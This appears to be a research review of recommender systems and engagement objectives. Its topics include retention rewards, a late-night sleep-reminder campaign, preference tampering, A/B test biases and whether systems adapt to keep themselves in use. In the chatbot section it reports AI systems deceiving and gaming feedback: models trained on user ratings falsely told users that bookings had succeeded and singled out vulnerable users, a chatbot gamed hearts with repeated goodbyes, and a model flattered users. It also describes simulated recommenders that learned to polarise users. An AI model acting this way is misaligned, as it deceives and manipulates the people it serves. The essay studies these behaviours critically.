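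They built three rewards from these findings. The first credits a Pin for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with later actions counting less. The second penalises Pins that people open and quickly abandon. The third doubles the training weight of Pins that people engage with outside their usual interests. In live tests on the home feed, each reward increased the number of visits that included a meaningful action by 0.1% to 0.36%. The first also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%.

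At first, the penalty applied to any Pin that a user abandoned within one second. The overall figures improved, but over a longer period less active users engaged less and retention among them fell. These users often went on to save or click after looking at a Pin for only a little over half a second. After the team cut the limit to half a second for them, the numbers of daily and weekly users rose among both less active and more active users.

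Netflix uses a similar approach, according to *GenRec* (2026), which describes a ranking model built on a large language model. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each kind of engagement is associated with outcomes such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. The kinds of engagement with stronger associations then count for more in training.

### The sleep reminders

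*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign in which one of China's largest short-video platforms encouraged users to go to bed. The campaign suggests that a recommender system can learn to keep people watching even when the company is trying to get them to stop.

The platform asked 28 celebrities to record videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it added a bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder. A typical user gets about 400 recommendations a day, so the platform directly changed very little of what anyone saw.

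Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the rest. The reminders reached 18.5% of the boosted users and 2.3% of the others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use was 2.18% higher in the boosted group. Time spent on live streams, which the experiment did not affect directly, was the same in both groups.

The difference outlasted the campaign. The next table uses weekly totals, which give slightly different figures for the campaign itself.

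| Period | Increase in late-night use | Increase in total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | 13.8% | 2.1% |
| 1 week later | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | 3.6% | No clear difference |

The late-night results are clear throughout, but the increases in total use after the campaign are much less certain because they are only about two standard errors from zero.

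If the bonus affected only the people who received a reminder because of it, their late-night use rose by 93% during the campaign. That is a huge effect for one short video. Late-night use fell by about 2% among people who had not used the app at night in the previous week, so a few may have taken the advice, but that fall could easily be due to chance.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed a taste that the system had under-served. In their model, the platform estimates how much a user likes celebrity content and changes the feed only when new evidence shifts that estimate by more than some threshold. Suppose celebrity content makes up 10% of a user's feed, the user would want 30%, and the threshold is 5 percentage points. In an ordinary week, the user sees so little of this content that their responses would close only a tenth of the gap. That would move the estimate by 2 points,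 so the feed stays the same. If their responses during the campaign close half the gap, the estimate moves by 10 points and celebrity content rises to 20% of the feed. The feed now suits the user better, so they watch more, even after the bonus has ended.

The campaign acted as exploration. The mix of recommendations changed and stayed different for the next eight weeks. During the campaign, games made up about 4.07% of the boosted group's recommendations, compared with 3.92% in the other group. The shares of anime and sports also rose, while those of news and cars fell. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign.

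### Other explanations for the extra viewing

Because the platform chose the boosted group at random, the increase in late-night use is much better established than the paper's explanation for it. Some details fit that explanation poorly. Celebrity entertainment's share rose by 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, a smaller gain than that of games. Many of the celebrities were singers or actors, yet music declined and film and television barely changed. The model also predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance.

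Late-night viewing could also have changed the mix by itself. If people watch more games and less news at 2 a.m. than at noon, a group that stays up later will see more games over the whole day, even if the system has learned nothing new about its users. The category figures cover whole days, so they can't rule this out.

The reminders may instead have worked as advertisements for the celebrities. If so, the proportion of recommended videos that people chose to watch should have risen most in categories close to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues found that it rose in almost every category, with no clear tendency to rise more in those close to celebrity content. The reminders might also have made people fonder of the app in general, but then time spent on live streams should have risen too, and it did not.

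Habit is harder to rule out. Someone who stays up watching videos one week may find it easier to do so the next. The effect on late-night use halved once the campaign ended and then faded slowly, as a weakening habit might. Luo and colleagues object that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of videos changed. But people could have formed a habit of watching late at night, whatever the videos were. Both explanations could also be partly right, if a better-matched feed kept people up at first and habit kept them up later.

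The platform could separate these explanations by boosting the reminders for two random groups and leaving one group's responses to them out of the training data. If only the group whose responses were included kept watching more, the cause would be the system's learning. If both groups did, the cause would be the users themselves.

If Luo and colleagues are right, a system can keep people up at night without a retention reward. By their account, this platform used an ordinary ranking score based on predicted engagement, and learning from that engagement would have been enough to produce the effect.

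### Satisfaction or habit?

Engineers who train on retention usually treat it as a sign of satisfaction. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, treat a user's return as an overall estimate of their satisfaction at the end of the previous session. They argue that addictive content may win clicks at first but that users soon stop liking it, so retention should reveal a problem that can't be seen in clicks. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) lists seven-day retention among its "user satisfaction metrics", along with watch time and likes.

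The best evidence for this view comes from a system trained on users' answers to a survey question. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) asked "Are you satisfied with this video?" under some videos. The question appeared in about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of people responded, so at most one view in 10,000 produced an answer. They trained a ranking model on these answers as well as ordinary engagement, and tested it for a week in two settings. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one setting and 0.5% in the other, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and seven-day retention rose by about 0.04% in both.

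So training on satisfaction can bring people back, but training on returns may not make them satisfied, because they may also come back for other reasons. Time spent in the app rose by 0.3 to 0.4% in the same tests, and longer sessions might encourage a habit. Users were also asked only about the video they were still watching, and a person can be satisfied with each video but regret spending two hours in the app.

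A version of return-based training for Kuaishou's search engine has the same ambiguity built into its reward. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, train a model to predict a "satisfaction" score for each search:

(1 − r) × (0.5 × e^(−g/c) + 0.5 × d)

If the user immediately rephrases the search, r is 1 and the score is zero. Otherwise r is 0, and the score is higher the sooner the user searches again. The variable g is the time until the next search relative to that user's usual gap, and c is a constant. The variable d is 1 if the user searches again the next day and 0 otherwise.

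The first part of the formula is a reasonable measure of whether a search worked. In a two-month test on 10% of search traffic, people rephrased their searches 0.3% less often under the new system, and more of them returned. The second part is more doubtful. Someone who learns how to fix a dripping tap may have no reason to search again for a week, and this reward would score that search lower than one by someone who searches compulsively.

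Habit could explain other results at least as well as satisfaction could. The Chinese platform ran its campaign because it considered too much late-night viewing unhealthy, yet the result would have counted as a success by a measure of use. Wang and colleagues selected behaviour that predicts a change from one active day a week to three or more. People who form a habit show the same change, whether or not they welcome it. When Facebook tested ranking the kinds of posts that users had called bad for the world lower, people opened the app less often.

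None of these studies measured habit directly. A company could do so by asking a random sample of users, a day or so after a visit, whether they were glad they had come back. It could then compare the answers under a policy trained on retention with those under the policy it replaced. If people returned more often but were no gladder, the company would have much less reason to call retention a measure of satisfaction. Even if they were gladder, the company would not know whether the system had served their existing tastes or changed them.

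## Does an engagement objective reward changing people?

Suppose a recommender system will make two recommendations to a user. Item A earns 0.6 in engagement and leaves the user's tastes unchanged, so it would earn 0.6 again. Item B earns 0.5 but shifts the user's tastes so that the next item earns 0.9. A system that maximizes engagement one recommendation at a time picks A twice and earns 1.2, while a system that maximizes the total over both picks B first and earns 1.4.

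An engagement objective can therefore reward changing people if training gives an item credit for what happens after it. If the second step counts γ times as much as the first, A scores 0.6 + 0.6γ and B scores 0.5 + 0.9γ, so B scores higher whenever γ is above one third. A ranking model trained on one response at a time effectively has a γ of zero. Kuaishou's RLUR, which learns from the gaps between visits, uses a γ of 0.95.

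Showing B can increase later engagement if the user becomes easier to predict, feels more strongly about a subject, or starts to want something the platform has in abundance. These changes are not necessarily bad for the user. B could, for example, be the first jazz record they hear.

The main results on this incentive come from work with simulated users published between 2020 and 2023. Later tests on live products mostly concern chatbots. No platform appears to have published a test of whether its recommender system learned to change users' tastes because doing so increased engagement.

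### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as any change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. A recommender system can change who uses it, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. It can also change what a given person likes. Either change can make clicks easier to predict, even if the system has become no better at predicting what its original users would have clicked on before the change. Some shifts are welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes drivers brake and the crashes it predicts become rarer.

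An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if enough training would lead the learner to pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if no amount of training would. In the opening example, the incentive to show B is present whichever system is used, because 1.4 is higher than 1.2, but it is hidden from the system that looks one step ahead.

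Krueger and colleagues built a game to test which training methods reveal such incentives. In the game, a learner repeatedly cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Cooperating, like showing item B, gives up some reward now for a larger gain later. The learner was trained to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should defect.

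With ordinary training, the learner did not cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and the procedure regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners cooperated under this procedure, although the reward was the same. A learner that has been cooperating benefits from its earlier moves, so it scores well in the comparison and the procedure copies it. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made cooperation more common. Supervised learning failed a similar test, in which a deliberately bad prediction made the next round easier to predict.

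Even without a population, making a learner ignore future rewards by setting γ to zero did not guarantee that it would defect. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It seldom changes its move, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defection followed defection and earned −0.5. As a result, its estimates no longer clearly favored defecting.

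Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that each one faces the effects of another's moves. With swapping, cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations with very frequent comparisons, where it still reached 20%.

Context swapping did not work well in the researchers' simulated news recommender. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users visited more often when they liked the top article more. Population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. Among systems with accuracy above 60%, those trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained normally. The researchers built the effects on users into the simulation, so the results are evidence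 about training methods, not about how real readers respond.

### What a system can learn and what it does learn

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study user tampering, where a system manipulates users' opinions to get more engagement later. They call tampering learnable if recommendations can affect a user's preferences and some such effect would raise the system's expected reward. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences.

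In the opening example, the two-step planner chooses B but would choose A if B had no effect on the user, so it exploits tampering. The one-step system chooses A whether or not B affects the user, so it does not. The definition also counts harmless cases as tampering, such as a system that plays someone an easy jazz record because they will enjoy more jazz later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that nearly all leading recommender designs based on reinforcement learning can learn to tamper with users. To test whether a system would do so, they trained a Q-learning system to make 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their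 own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

With left-wing users, the system learned what they liked in roughly the first quarter of the session. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before switching to left-wing articles for the second half. With right-wing users, it did the same with left-wing and right-wing articles swapped. It largely followed the tastes of the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

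The possible gain is large. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate would bring 12 clicks. If seven right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the limit, they would bring about 0.7 clicks and the remaining 23 left-wing articles about 17, for a total of about 18.

Yet a simple rule that made its first ten recommendations at random and then stuck with the most successful source earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. But about a third of the simple rule's random choices would also have come from the opposing side, so it probably polarised users by accident and earned more reward as a result. Comparing the two strategies is therefore a poor way to measure how much tampering increased the reward.

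The strategy also depends on people reacting against opposing views. In De Pasquale and colleagues' model, where people move towards whatever they see, showing right-wing articles to left-wing users would make those users less likely to click on left-wing articles.

### Estimating the change before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that platforms predict how a new policy would change people before they release it. The platform first trains a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's current tastes as a list of numbers, and a fixed formula turns those numbers into the chance of choosing each item. If the predicted choices match the real ones, the estimated tastes are probably reasonable. The platform then simulates the new policy by repeatedly using the model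 to predict a user's next choice and adding that choice to the user's history.

A designer has to decide which changes in users' tastes are a problem. Carroll and colleagues compare the user's predicted tastes with two reference points: the user's initial tastes and the tastes the user would develop if recommendations were random. They estimate how engaging the chosen items would have been to someone with each of these reference tastes, and add the estimates to the objective.

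Suppose the item that earns 0.9 after B would have earned 0.3 under the user's initial tastes. If those tastes are the only reference point, B scores 1.4 for engagement plus 0.8 (0.5 + 0.3) under the initial tastes, for a total of 2.2. A scores 1.2 on both measures, for a total of 2.4, so the two-step planner now chooses A.

In their simulation, users became more predictable when they acquired certain tastes, so a long-term planner could score higher by shifting users toward those tastes. The next table shows average totals over a session. The penalised systems' objective included both reference points.

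| System | Actual engagement | Engagement under initial tastes | Engagement under tastes formed by random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, long-term planning raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing items that they would have placed no value on at the start. The one-step system also changed people's tastes, though by less, so removing the reward for changing people does not stop a system from changing them as a side effect.

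With the penalty, the long-term system stayed much closer to both reference points, and its engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but companies that value gains of a fraction of a percent would probably consider it large.

These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users' tastes change. When the researchers instead used a model learned from simulated records, the penalised system still did far better, totalling 15.5 across the three measures against 3.4 for the unpenalised system. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly but estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.2, about twice its true value.

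A real platform would also have to assume how tastes lead to choices, because it can never observe tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

### Evidence from live products

The sleep-reminder campaign is the closest thing to a test on a deployed recommender system. But the platform itself set off the change in what people watched, and Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed a taste that people already had. The campaign did not test whether a system would learn to create new tastes because doing so increases engagement.

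A platform could test this by training two versions on the same data, one with γ at zero and one with a high γ, and running them on random groups of users for several months. It would then show both groups the same feed and compare what they chose. If the high-γ group's tastes had moved further towards whatever earns the most engagement, training for long-term reward would be the likely cause. RLUR's published test counted visits and returning users, which could rise either because tastes changed or because the service improved.

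There is more evidence on chatbots, because companies have begun to train them on users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to tell users that a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed. In therapy-style chats where only 2% of users would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, the models learned to recognise those users and encouraged only them.

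Much of this exploits people without needing to change them. One of the four settings comes closer to the opening example. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic. Theory suggests that longer conversations should make manipulation worse, but they saw no clear increase with up to ten turns, possibly because training became unstable.

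They also tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test of Meta's chatbot. Users can add a heart to a message, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained versions of the chatbot to earn hearts as well as to be helpful and safe. The version trained with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them, or about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100.

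The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and some conversations consisted of repeated farewells. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The reward covered one message at a time, so the chatbot learned to exploit a habit users already had and was not rewarded for changing their later behavior. Han and colleagues suggest trying retention as a signal, which would also reward later effects.

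OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, whose training included a similar signal, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model began flattering users, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The A/B tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, but it had changed several things at once, so their separate effect is unclear.

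OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce the reward for flattery if users tire of it. But training a model directly on how satisfied people were weeks later would also reward it for making people easier to satisfy.

Users' ratings may favour some changes in what people believe. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In a sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential to do so got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also better than average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They were worse than average when users had acted against their own values or judged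 by values that weren't theirs, often because the users said they regretted it.

Training on human preferences does not necessarily encourage distortion. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such responses, generated 32 answers to each, and selected answers with a preference model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Stronger selection did not change the rate of problem responses much. However, this preference model had also been trained for honesty and harmlessness, which may have offset the effect of raw ratings.

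### Could a system gain by shaping creators?

Krueger and colleagues' definition covers any change in an algorithm's inputs, including the arrival of new videos. If item B were a format that creators would copy, and the copies earned 0.9 next month, the sums in the opening example would be the same. This extension to creators is an inference, because none of the simulations of hidden incentives, tampering or preference shifts includes creators who respond to the recommender.

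The gain is plausible. In Chen and colleagues' model of attention subsidies, a platform earns more by showing people some poor matches because this motivates creators. But the designers choose the rule in that model, while a learning system would have to discover the benefit from its data, which is much harder. A method like RLUR follows one user at a time. Showing one person a video barely affects what its creator makes next, and even when it does, the new video is shown mostly to other people.

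Ordinary A/B tests would also tend to hide this incentive. Suppose a version running on 5% of users promotes a format even though this lowers current engagement, and creators respond with better videos. Those videos reach users of both versions, so both gain engagement, but only the new version has the initial loss. Context swapping has a similar effect. By contrast, each user normally stays with one version, so a version that changes its users keeps the resulting gain if the test lasts long enough. A test that pairs each version with its own creators, as Yao and colleagues did on Instagram, would measure effects on creators better, but it would also favour versions that gain by shaping what creators make.

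### Changes people want

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that preventing recommender systems from changing preferences would be a mistake, because people sometimes want their preferences to change. For example, a person who dislikes mushrooms may wish they liked them. Ashton and Franklin object to Carroll and colleagues' use of random recommendations as a standard for natural change, because penalising departures from that standard also penalises changes that users welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method is cautious and will sometimes penalise harmless policies.

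Ashton and Franklin propose that recommender systems learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a kind of film but wishes they didn't. People also care about how their tastes change. They may be happy to develop a taste by exploring but object if a company causes the same change without their permission. A system could tell users how an item is likely to affect them and ask for consent, somewhat like film ratings, which warn viewers what to expect.

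This gives a reason to treat the jazz record and the polarising articles differently, even though both count as tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. But it requires information that clicks don't provide, since a guilty pleasure and an innocent one can produce the same viewing history. The system would also have to predict how each item changes people, a problem Carroll and colleagues have solved only in simulation.

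Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could try to change the meta-preferences too. They argue that these are more stable than everyday preferences, but leave open how easily a system could shift them. Asking people what they want to become before the system has had much influence on them would be safer. Their approval afterwards is weaker evidence, because the change may have produced it. The Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs also rated their conversations highly.

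## Can a recommender system be said to adapt to keep itself in use?

A retention objective keeps people coming back to a platform, but it does not keep a particular model in place. Kuaishou adopted RLUR because users returned more often under it than under the older method, and the company would presumably replace RLUR with a better method for the same reason. Whether a recommender system adapts to keep itself in use therefore depends largely on what "itself" refers to.

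"Itself" could mean the trained model, the set of numbers that one round of training produced. Each retraining replaces those numbers, and a new ranking model for YouTube's watch page takes only hours to train. "Itself" could also mean the policy, which survives retraining if the new numbers lead to much the same choices. It could mean the objective, which usually lasts longer, though YouTube switched its objective from clicks to watch time in 2012. Or it could mean the whole platform, which has lasted through many models and at least one objective, but the platform includes the engineers who decide what to replace.

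The claim that such a system adapts to keep itself in use has at least four readings, and each needs different evidence.

| Reading | What stays in use | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers train it on continued use | The platform | A training objective that rewards return visits, and a test showing that it works |
| Engineers keep the versions that raise use | Traits that pass from version to version | Records of which versions the company kept or dropped, and why |
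| It maintains the conditions of its own operation, as an organism does | The whole arrangement of software and people | Processes inside the arrangement that make and repair its parts |
| It acts in order to avoid replacement | A particular model or policy | Behaviour that changes when replacement depends on it |

### Training on continued use

RLUR, which learns from the gaps between users' visits, satisfies the first reading. YouTube's watch-page ranking model, described in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), comes close. It uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of each ranking, but its reward comes from what users do within a session.

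Neither model's training signal measures whether the model stays in use. RLUR's inputs describe the user, the user's recent responses and the candidate videos, and YouTube's model receives the user's state and the candidates. If engineers planned to replace either model tomorrow, its inputs tonight would not change, so neither would its choices. The objective is to bring the user back to the app, and a return visit counts the same whichever model is running by then.

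### The versions that engineers keep

Engineers also choose between versions, and this affects which traits last. Wang and colleagues describe the work at YouTube as two problems, one inside the other. Let Φ stand for everything engineers can set, such as the structure of the network and the definition of the reward, and let θ stand for the numbers inside the model. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the θ that minimises a training error L:

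θ*(Φ) = argmin L(θ, Φ)

The outer problem is to find the Φ whose trained model does best on the company's main metrics, M, without exceeding limits on costs such as computing:

Φ* = argmax M(θ*(Φ))

A recommender system can be trained to maximize one measure but kept in use because of another. For example, training might reward long views while the company keeps whichever version brings in the most revenue.

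At YouTube, AI agents built on Google's Gemini models now do much of the outer search. One agent runs every five minutes to propose changes to the code, train the altered models and score them on recorded data. Another ranks the candidates once a day, puts the best into live tests and stops testing those that have fallen behind. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final metrics. The number of experiments has risen from between one and ten a week to around a hundred.

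One change that YouTube kept added a gate to the ranking network. The network computes 32 numbers and multiplies each by another learned number between 0 and 1, so it can mute a signal in some situations and let it through in others. The gate raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.06% and a metric for the page by 0.14%. This trait carried over into a later version, in which the agent changed the gate's formula. That change raised the page's metric by another 0.12%, with no clear effect on YouTube as a whole.

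Wang and colleagues don't name the metrics, so the gate is good evidence that YouTube keeps what scores well but weaker evidence that it keeps what raises use. Kuaishou is a clearer case. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents there that turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes in three weeks and increased the time users spent in the app by 0.561%. Facebook's experiment with "bad for the world" posts is clearer still, because the company held back a version that made people open the app less often.

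Companies don't always select the version of a recommender system that people use most. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that adjusts recommendations in a short-video shopping service, and its main reported result is a 4.829% rise in the value of goods sold. A company that selects for sales might keep a version that gets people to buy quickly and leave.

The new versions mostly differ from the old ones in small ways. Without instructions to be bolder, YouTube's agent would propose a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11. *AutoRSE* (2026) gave agents a strong published algorithm, one processor and 12 hours to improve it, and found that most of their gains came from engineering refinements and few from new ideas. But according to *RecHarness* (2026), agents that are free to choose their own direction spread their trials too widely, and few of the trials succeed.

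Where companies keep the versions of a recommender system that people use most, the system adapts to keep people using it, roughly as a breed of wheat adapts to a farm. The farmer sows seed from the plants that yielded most, and after enough seasons the crop suits the soil, although no plant did anything to stay in the field. How well a recommender system adapts depends on whether the companies' tests pick the versions that keep people using it.

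### The incumbent's advantage

During an A/B test of a new recommender system, the existing system usually still serves most users. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) argues that this often favours the existing system, because users, creators and training data have all adjusted to it. Zheng and Zhao work at Roblox, a platform where people play games made by other users.

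Algorithm adaptation bias is the test estimate minus the full-deployment effect. The test estimate is the difference in results between the two groups in the experiment. The full-deployment effect is the new system's result when it serves everyone minus the incumbent's result when it serves everyone, in each case after users and creators have adjusted.

Suppose an incumbent system scores 100 on some measure of use, and a new system would score 105 if it served everyone but scores 99 in a small test.

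| | Small test | Full deployment | Test minus full deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 99 | 105 | −6 |
| Incumbent | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| New system minus incumbent | −1 | 5 | −6 |

The bias is −1 − 5 = −6, so an engineer who trusts the test rejects the better system. The last column shows that the test understates the new system's score by 6, because the available content is still adapted to the incumbent. The incumbent scores the same as usual because hardly anything has changed for it.

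Creators can produce such a gap by continuing to make what the incumbent rewards. Suppose the new system is good at finding viewers for long lessons, and a lesson needs 1,000 views to be worth making. A lesson would get 10,000 views if the new system served everyone and 300 if the incumbent did. In a test on 2% of users, it gets about 0.02 × 10,000 + 0.98 × 300 = 494 views, so nobody makes one. The new system is therefore tested with almost none of the lessons it is good at recommending.

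Running the test for longer wouldn't help, because a lesson would still get 494 views. The test would have to cover just over 7% of users before a lesson was worth making, and creators would also have to notice that it was. Creators on Twitter and the Asian short-video platform responded only slightly to extra exposure, which suggests that this part of the bias is limited, though a new ranking rule may affect what people post more than how much they post.

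Zheng and Zhao describe other sources of bias. A video may need a large audience before it can go viral, and a multiplayer game needs enough people online at once. Payments to creators may still follow the old rules. The new model also learns from data that the incumbent collected, and *DPR* (2023) argues that a new model inherits its predecessor's pattern of exposure this way. If the incumbent seldom showed lessons, its logs contain little evidence about who would like them.

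The definition assumes that the behavior of users and creators eventually stabilizes under each system. In some of the exposure games described earlier, creators' behavior never does. The full-deployment effect and the bias would then both depend on when the company measured the effect.

### Two launches at Roblox

Zheng and Zhao give two examples from their own experiments. In the first, the company redesigned the thumbnails in its recommendation feed and released the new format in two phases, to different groups of users. Tests before each release showed no significant effect on the main metrics, but the metrics improved after each release. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators updated their thumbnails to suit the new format, and that the system then gave more exposure to content that looked good in it.

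The second example covers changes to the ranking objective and to the weights used in training. The gains were small in tests before launch and consistently larger in measurements after launch.

This evidence is thin. Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes, and if they compared figures from before and after each launch, a busy season or another change to the product could also explain the improvement. In the thumbnail example, if creators had updated their thumbnails after the first release, the new thumbnails should have improved the results of the test before the second release, but that test also found no improvement. The explanation could still hold if the two groups of users play different games.

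Roblox launched the changes in both examples, so the incumbent's advantage did not keep it in use. Companies may launch a change with a neutral test result because they like the design or want it for other reasons. Neither example shows a better system losing, as happens in the table above. Such cases would be hard to find because a company that rejects a system never learns how it would have done with everyone using it. To find out, the company could launch a few randomly chosen systems that lost their tests across whole countries and leave them running for several months.

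An engineer would reject a better system if the bias were negative and larger than the true gain, so even a small bias can matter when gains are tiny. A system that would raise a metric by 0.06%, as YouTube's gate did, would appear harmful if the bias were −0.07 percentage points.

Zheng and Zhao suggest either training each version only on data from its own users or increasing the new version's share of users in stages, including one where each version serves half. Separate data would be expensive, and creators would still face an audience served mostly by the incumbent. The staged approach handles the problem with creators better. If the new version's score rose in proportion to its share, it would reach 102 at the halfway stage and win the test unless the incumbent's score had also risen by 2 or more.

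### When the challenger has the advantage

Shared data can also favour the new version. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies two algorithms that learn from each other's users. Often one does most of the exploring, and the other benefits from the results without the losses that exploring brings.

Brennan and colleagues looked for this in a test on a large recommender system that promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. People in the other countries also engaged more with new content, especially where viewing habits before the test had been similar to those in the test countries. Data on what people in the test countries liked had apparently influenced everyone's recommendations. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation between countries doesn't firmly establish the cause.

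*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that such leaks can make the worse algorithm win, for some simple learning algorithms. Suppose there are two videos, and viewers like A 50% of the time and B 60% of the time. A greedy algorithm tries each video once and from then on shows whichever has the higher share of likes. There is a 20% chance that the first viewer of A likes it and the first viewer of B doesn't. B's share is then zero and A's never falls to zero, so the algorithm always shows A and gets an average of 0.1 fewer likes per view than it would by showing B. Averaged over all possible starts, the greedy algorithm loses at least 0.02 likes per view.

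A more careful algorithm shows the video with the better record 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. Once it has enough data, it shows A in 5% of views and loses only 0.005 likes per view, so it is clearly better on its own. But if the two algorithms share data in a test, the greedy one learns from the other's random choices that B is better. It then shows B every time and loses almost nothing, while the careful algorithm still loses likes by exploring. The greedy one wins the test, but if the company launches it everywhere, it no longer gets the data from random choices that led to its good result.

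Li and colleagues propose a check that fits the usual practice of launching in stages. If overall results get worse as more users are switched to the algorithm that appeared to win the test, that algorithm was probably the wrong choice.

Tests select for versions of a recommender that win tests, which only roughly means versions that raise use. The existing recommender also did not gain its advantage over replacements by adapting. A feed that listed posts newest first would have the same advantage if creators had spent years learning when to post.

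### Traits with functions but no aims

Philosophers of biology have worked out how a trait can exist because of what it does without anyone having intended it. Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973) that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. Hearts pump blood, and animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't why animals have hearts, so making the noise is not a function of the heart.

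Suppose an engineer rewrites part of a recommender system to save memory, and the new version happens to show more videos that end on a cliffhanger. People come back for the next part, so the new version gets more visits than the old one in a test. The company keeps it without knowing why it did better, and copies the code into later versions. On Wright's account, the function of that code is now to bring people back, even though the engineer didn't intend this and the model has no representation of a return visit.

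The company in this story does aim to increase use, since it chose the version with more visits. But the explanation doesn't depend on that aim. Imagine twenty small apps whose owners never run tests, each with some quirk in its ranking. The apps whose quirks happen to bring people back survive, the others close, and new apps copy the survivors' code. The remaining quirks exist because they increased use, even though nobody chose them for that reason.

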